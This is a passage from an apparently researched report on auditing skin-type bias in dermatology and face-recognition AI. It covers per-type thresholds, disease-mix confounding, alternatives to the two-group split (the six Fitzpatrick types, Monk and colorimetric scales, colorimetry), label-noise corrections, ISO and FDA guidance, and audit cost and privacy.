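Stothers, Xu and colleagues studied psoriasis, the disease for which Fitzpatrick devised his first questionnaire, in *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*. Doctors choose treatments partly by how much of the body a rash covers. A segmentation program estimates this area by giving each pixel a probability of being diseased and marking the pixels above a threshold. If the probabilities are lower on dark skin, using the same threshold for all skin types leaves part of the rash unmarked.

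The team collected 754 images from six atlases, and a dermatologist assigned the skin types. They trained three networks without skin type labels, chose thresholds on a separate set of images, and tested the networks on the rest. The Dice score measures how well the area marked by a network overlaps the true rash. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The table shows the results for U-Net, a widely used network.

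| Type | Images | Dice, common threshold | Dice, own threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 85 | 0.569 | 0.575 |
| II | 350 | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| III | 145 | 0.649 | 0.650 |
| IV | 96 | 0.691 | 0.657 |
| V | 62 | 0.557 | 0.563 |
| VI | 16 | 0.475 | 0.590 |

Only type VI gained much from its own threshold. The other two networks also improved on type VI, from 0.556 to 0.656 and from 0.535 to 0.594. The best thresholds for types I to V were close to the common one, but the best threshold for type VI was far lower. A single threshold for types IV to VI would probably have missed this, because types IV and V make up 91% of the images in that group.

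With the common threshold, U-Net did best on type IV and worst on type VI. Weighted by the number of images, its score would be about 0.62 for the darker group and 0.60 for the lighter group, so a two-group audit would have found no problem on darker skin.

The evidence for the size of the gain is weak because the team had only 16 type VI images, with about five for choosing the threshold and six for testing it. Separate thresholds also made some results worse, including U-Net's on type IV. To use the method, a clinic must know each patient's skin type. Stothers and colleagues argue that this is now easy because programs can identify skin type with over 95% accuracy. They cite Groh's paper for that figure, but the best automatic method in that paper came within one type of the human label on only 70% of images.

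### Diseases and image sources that differ between types

A classifier can be more accurate for one skin type than another even if skin tone has no effect, because some diseases are easier to recognise than others and their frequency varies with skin type. In Fitzpatrick 17k, the average skin type for a condition ranges from 1.77 for one form of basal cell carcinoma to 4.25 for pityriasis rubra pilaris, a scaly rash.

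The lighter and darker groups in Diverse Dermatology Images still differ in their diagnoses, despite the matching. Daneshjou and colleagues could not always find the same diagnosis on light skin, and sometimes substituted a similar one to keep the ratio of malignant to benign lesions equal. Of the 48 malignant lesions on types V and VI, 32 were of uncommon kinds, compared with seven of the 49 on types I and II. The team repeated the tests without uncommon diseases, and added the combined judgement of three dermatologists who saw the same photographs.

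| | AUC, all diseases, I–II | AUC, all diseases, V–VI | AUC, common only, I–II | AUC, common only, V–VI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 program | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Excluding the uncommon diseases eliminated the AUC gap for ModelDerm and the dermatologists, but left it close to its original size for the other two programs, so disease mix does not fully explain the gap. These figures are uncertain because only 16 malignant lesions remained on skin types V and VI.

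Daneshjou and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of diverse training data. When they trained DeepDerm further on part of their own dataset, its AUC rose to 0.72 for types I and II and 0.74 for types V and VI. The gap also closed for the HAM10000 program. But the extra training gave the programs examples of both darker skin and uncommon diseases, so it is unclear which of the two mattered.

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google system on patients from 22 clinics around San Francisco. They modelled its errors using skin type, age, sex, disease category and image quality together. Disease category was associated with errors, but skin type was not. When they resampled the cases to match the diseases in the system's development data, its accuracy on clinicians' photographs rose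 from 74% to 84%. But only 63 patients had type V or VI skin, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference for them.

The effect of skin type can also change direction from one disease to another. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) reports on classifiers trained on types I and II. For neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases, accuracy was 31.1% on types III and IV and 24.3% on types V and VI. For psoriasis, it was 49.5% on types III and IV and 75.3% on types V and VI. An average over all diseases would depend on how many cases of each the test set contained.

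Image sources also vary by skin type. In Stothers and colleagues' collection, a Brazilian atlas supplied 40 of the 62 type V images but only two of the 350 type II images. Comparing those two types therefore also means comparing atlases, which may differ in cameras, lighting and severity of disease. The reversal between Groh's two atlases shows how much the source can matter.

One way to adjust for disease is to compare light and dark skin within each diagnosis. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, did this for the signs that dermatologists had marked on Fitzpatrick 17k images, such as redness. For each sign, they fitted the model

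log odds of marking the sign = baseline for the disease + β × dark

where "dark" is 1 for types V and VI and 0 for types I and II. Each disease has its own baseline, so β measures the difference between dark and light skin after removing differences in disease mix. For the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked redness were only 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. The odds for darkened patches were 6.2 times as high. Scaling and small bumps, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

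Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so Li and colleagues suspect that annotators missed some of it. The difference in darkened patches may be partly real, because inflammation leaves them more often on darker skin. A network trained on these annotations also predicted redness less often on dark skin. If the annotators did miss redness, an audit that scored the network against their labels would count some of its mistakes as correct.

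An auditor could apply the same model to a classifier's errors by replacing "marking the sign" with "giving a wrong diagnosis". The model would still not account for differences in disease stage, body site and photography. It also works only for diseases with images from both skin groups, so a comparison of type VI with lighter skin would have to leave out at least 25 of the 114 conditions in Fitzpatrick 17k.

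## Ways to report skin type without the two-group split

An auditor can avoid the two-group split by reporting the six Fitzpatrick types separately, by labelling people on a scale with more shades, or by measuring their skin or asking them about it. Reporting the types separately takes the least work, because it can be done with any audit that recorded all six.

### Keeping the six types

Suppose an auditor tests the first imaginary classifier, whose errors rise from type IV onwards, on the 500 people in IJB-A. The numbers of people below are real, while the errors are invented but close to what the classifier's error rates predict.

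| Type | People | Errors | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 13 | 0 | 0% | 0–24.7% |
| II | 165 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.1–4.3% |
| III | 220 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.5–4.6% |
| IV | 63 | 3 | 4.8% | 1.0–13.3% |
| V | 10 | 2 | 20.0% | 2.5–55.6% |
| VI | 29 | 7 | 24.1% | 10.3–43.5% |

With the counts and intervals in the table, readers can see that a small group's rate is imprecise. The classifier clearly does worse on type VI than on types II and III, but the 20% rate for type V could easily be due to chance. For rare types, the intervals are too wide to be of much use.

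The **worst-to-best gap** among skin types is 24.1 percentage points here, compared with 10.3 for the usual two groups. Adding more people of type IV would shrink the two-group gap but not this one. However, the worst-to-best gap tends to be too large, and the best rate here comes from only 13 people. A comparison chosen before the test, type VI minus type II, gives 22.9 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 39.

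**A trend model.** This uses everyone in the test set and the order of the types, so small groups matter less. The simplest version is

log odds of an error = a + b × type

with the types numbered 1 to 6. Fitted to the table, it estimates that the odds of an error multiply by about 2.5 with each step (interval 1.8 to 3.5). Because the steps are uneven, an auditor could replace the type numbers with average lightness values such as those Sommers and colleagues measured, and add a squared term to look for errors that peak in the middle.

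**Partial pooling.** This is a compromise between a type's own noisy rate and the merged rate:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × merged rate

The weight w on a type's own raw rate is the variance of the true rates between types, divided by the sum of that variance and the type's sampling variance. Estimates for small groups therefore depend more on the other groups' rates. If the true rates for types IV to VI have a standard deviation of 8 points, the estimate for type V falls from 20% to 14.9%, close to the true 15%. But the estimate for type VI falls from 24.1% to 19.7%, further from the true 25%. Because pooling can understate a failure on the darkest skin, an auditor should report the raw rates beside the pooled ones.

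An auditor can report the gap between lighter and darker groups at more than one cut point. The gap is 3.8 points with a cut between types II and III, 10.3 between III and IV, and 21.1 between IV and V. Publishing all three shows how much the result depends on the cut and prevents the auditor from reporting only the most striking one, although each figure still merges skin types into two groups.

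Direct standardisation makes test sets with different mixes of skin types comparable by weighting each type's error rate by a fixed share instead of its share of the test set. With equal weights, the darker group's error rate is (4.8 + 20.0 + 24.1) / 3 = 16.3%, compared with 11.8% when the types are merged in the usual way. However, the ten people of type V then carry a third of the weight, so one more error among them would raise the darker group's rate by 3.3 points.

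All these methods take the labels as given, and none can separate the varied people within type VI.

### Scales with more shades

The Monk scale describes only how skin looks. Ellis Monk designed its ten shades to cover the diversity of skin tones in North and South America. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports that how the colours were chosen is not publicly known. The scale comes as shaded orbs for annotators and as flat swatches for researchers who need exact colour values. Schumann and colleagues released their example photographs to help train annotators.

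The main evidence for the Monk scale's inclusiveness is a survey of 2,214 people in the United States, reported in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (Monk and Eyee, 2024). The survey compared the scale with the Fitzpatrick scale and the 40-shade palette of the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents, especially women, people of colour and people with darker skin, found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two. The Monk and Fenty scales did not differ significantly, even though Fenty's has 30 more shades. The survey measured whether people felt represented, not whether annotators can choose the right shade, and Monk was evaluating his own scale.

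Cook and colleagues, who work with the US Department of Homeland Security, built a ten-shade alternative, the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, from 2,517 colorimeter measurements of faces. They fitted curves that predict hue and colour strength from lightness, then used the curves to work out the full colour of each shade from its lightness. Unlike the Fitzpatrick types, the shades are evenly spaced in lightness, about 5.6 points apart from 20 to 70.

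The team asked 1,747 volunteers to rate their own skin on all three scales and measured the skin of their hands.

| Scale | Change in skin lightness (L*) per step | Variance in ratings explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitzpatrick | 14.7 points | 30% |
| Monk | 7.4 points | 57% |
| Colorimetric | 4.9 points | 61% |

The variance figures come from models that also include race and, for the two colour palettes, test conditions, so skin colour alone explains less. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Fitzpatrick types as auditors use them, because the volunteers chose among written descriptions rather than colours. The colorimetric palette was more accurate than Monk's, mainly because Monk's lighter shades were a poor match for the skin of the people who chose them. Neither palette captured hue well, and the whole range of hue among the volunteers amounted to little more than one step.

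Race still influenced the ratings when the scales had more shades. In a second experiment, 1,523 people rated photographs of four Black and four white volunteers. At the same measured lightness, they rated the Black volunteers 2.2 steps darker on the colorimetric scale and 2.1 steps darker on Monk's. On the Monk scale, average ratings were below about 5 for every white volunteer's photographs and above it for every Black volunteer's. Splitting the scale there would have sorted these eight people exactly by race, even though some of the Black volunteers had skin as light as that of some white volunteers. Eight faces are too few to estimate how large this bias is in general.

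A finer scale does not help if the auditor then merges the results into two groups. For example, merging the Monk shades in Meta's FACET results hides most of the difference in recall between people with the lightest and darkest skin.

Software can perform poorly even with only two skin tone classes. In *Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark for Skin Tone Classification in the Wild*, Matias, Costa and colleagues (2026) tested an older two-class program on images with Monk labels. It was right for 89% of their own images but only 53% of those in Casual Conversations v2, where guessing would be right half the time. Their own ten-shade network chose the exact shade for 43% of their images and 26% of those in Casual Conversations v2, and came within one shade for 87% and 71%.

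Reporting results for all ten Monk shades also takes more data, especially for the darkest shades. Matias and colleagues combined seven face collections to get 3,564 people, but only one collection, from Africa, included people with shades 7 to 10. When they ran their network on popular face collections, including FACET, it assigned shades 6 to 10 to very few people. FACET's human annotators had used those shades for about a quarter of their labels, so Monk labels from a program and from a person are not interchangeable.

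### Measuring skin or asking people

A colorimeter avoids most of the problems of rating by eye. Cook and colleagues took readings on both sides of the face and on both hands, averaged each pair, and recalibrated the device twice a day. Readings from the left and right sides of the same person differed by about 3.5 units of colour distance. Volunteers also picked a Monk shade for themselves, and seven of the ten shades were at least 15 units from the average skin colour of the people who chose them.

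If skin colour is measured, an auditor can plot errors against lightness or individual typology angle (ITA) without grouping people. The person has to be present for the measurement, which rules out photographs from the web. Public measurements can help in designing scales. The University of Leeds' *Making skin colour research more inclusive* describes the International Skin Spectra Archive, which has more than 15,000 records from over 2,000 people, and warns against treating darker skin tones as a single category. The archive can't be used to test a face classifier because it holds readings of reflected light rather than images of faces.

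Software that calculates ITA from photographs is a cheaper substitute. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) found that one such program agreed with human raters about as well as two raters agreed with each other on the Fitzpatrick scale. That is a low standard, and the method has been much less accurate on photographs taken in uncontrolled lighting.

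An auditor who collects new pictures with consent can also ask people to report their own skin tone, as Sony AI did for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in Nature in 2025, participants chose their natural skin tone from six colours, each tagged with a Fitzpatrick type. They also chose their apparent skin tone in each picture from the same colours. An auditor can therefore compare errors grouped by a person's usual skin tone with errors grouped by how their skin looked that day.

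FHIBE's colours, like the Fitzpatrick scale, distinguish darker skin tones less finely than lighter ones. Converted to lightness (L*), the colours for types I to VI are about 74, 69, 63, 57, 47 and 35. Adjacent types differ by 5 to 6 points from I to IV, but by 10 to 12 points from IV to VI.

Race also biases self-reports, but less than it biases ratings of other people. In Cook and colleagues' first experiment, white volunteers chose lighter Monk shades than Black volunteers with equally light skin, a difference equivalent to 8.6 points of L*. When people rated photographs of others, the difference was 17.6 points.

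### Allowing for wrong labels

Where an auditor has to rely on predicted labels, a statistical test can take their errors into account. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, developed one for checking who is in a face dataset, for example whether men and women have the same mix of skin types. It works roughly as follows:

1. Label some of the faces by hand, train a neural network on them, and let it predict the rest.
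2. Measure how often the network is wrong on faces with known labels.
3. Randomly change a matching share of the predicted labels, in a way that tends to make the groups more alike. Leave the hand-made labels as they are.
4. Test whether the groups still differ.
5. Repeat many times and take the median p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same.

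The correction mattered because the network was right for only 76% of computer-generated faces and at most 65% of celebrity photographs. The correction changed the results of 88 of the 126 comparisons between men and women, making 84 of them more lenient.

Lafargue and colleagues chose this leniency because they would rather miss some differences than put users off with false alarms. For an audit of error rates, the priority is arguably the reverse, since a missed disparity leaves people with a system that fails them. Their method also does not test error rates, so an auditor would have to adapt it. A simpler check is to calculate the results separately with each annotator's labels, which is possible for Fitzpatrick 17k because it has two sets of labels.

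The team's three annotators could hardly tell types III and IV apart, so the team merged them and used five classes. The usual two-group split depends on telling those same two types apart.

### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

The main international standard for this kind of testing is ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024 (ISO, 2024). It sets requirements for estimating and reporting how the performance of biometric systems, such as face recognition, varies between demographic groups. It covers statements of statistical uncertainty and what ISO calls "phenotypic measures", meaning observable traits such as skin tone. According to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*, the standard's editors were Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, who also helped build the colorimetric scale. ISO already lists the standard for revision.

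The US standards agency NIST grouped people by sex, age, and race or country of birth in its large 2019 study of demographic effects in face recognition. It has not organised its face recognition tests by skin type. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between demographic groups remained in the September 2026 results for matching one photograph to another. Country of birth is easy to obtain from official records, but grouping people by it does not separate the effects of skin tone and facial features.

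The most detailed official guidance on skin tone concerns pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Some are less accurate on dark skin. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft for manufacturers from the US regulator, the FDA, recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults and recording both Monk shade and ITA. It divides the Monk shades into three groups (1–4, 5–7 and 8–10) and recommends that each include at least a quarter of the participants.

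The draft deals with several of the problems that merging causes:

- **Composition:** At least half of the people in the darkest group must have an ITA of −50° or below, so a manufacturer cannot fill the group with its lightest members.
- **Differences between groups:** The largest difference in average error between any two groups must stay below 3.5 percentage points at low oxygen levels and 1.5 at higher ones.
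- **Trend:** The same limits apply to the change in average error over 100° of ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin.
- **Uncertainty:** The device must meet each limit with 95% confidence, not just on average.

The group comparison can catch errors that peak on medium skin, which a straight-line trend would miss. The trend, in turn, uses differences within each group. An auditor of computer vision systems could copy the whole design, although its limits apply only to blood oxygen.

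The FDA has not yet finalised these recommendations, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that doing so is only a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Even then, they would not be binding, and manufacturers have often ignored the FDA's earlier advice to test on diverse skin. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter. It found that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

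### Cost, privacy and older audits

Reporting results for more skin-type groups requires testing more people. If a system's true error rate on a skin type is 15%, an auditor needs about 200 people of that type to measure it to within five percentage points. An audit therefore needs about 400 people for two groups, 1,200 for six types and 2,000 for ten shades, and twice as many to report men and women separately. The testing company iBeta recruits extra people to enlarge each demographic group when it tests under the ISO standard, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias*. Stricter criteria also make it harder for manufacturers' devices to pass, and Medical Brief reports that many oximeters that passed under the old rules would fail the FDA's new accuracy test.

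Publishing a skin type label for each person lets other researchers regroup the results, but it reduces privacy by attaching a physical trait to an identifiable face. FHIBE releases disability, height and weight only as totals, but puts no such restriction on skin tone. An auditor can avoid individual labels by publishing the number of people and errors for each combination of skin type and gender. Readers can then group the results however they like, although a combination with only one or two people may still reveal how the system classified a particular person.

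A table that reports results for each Fitzpatrick type can still be compared with older audits, because anyone can combine types I to III and types IV to VI to get the traditional gap. Results reported in Monk shades or ITA can't be compared this way, because neither converts exactly into Fitzpatrick types. Auditors can address this by labeling some of the old pictures on both scales. This is now difficult for Gender Shades, because the Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the portraits.
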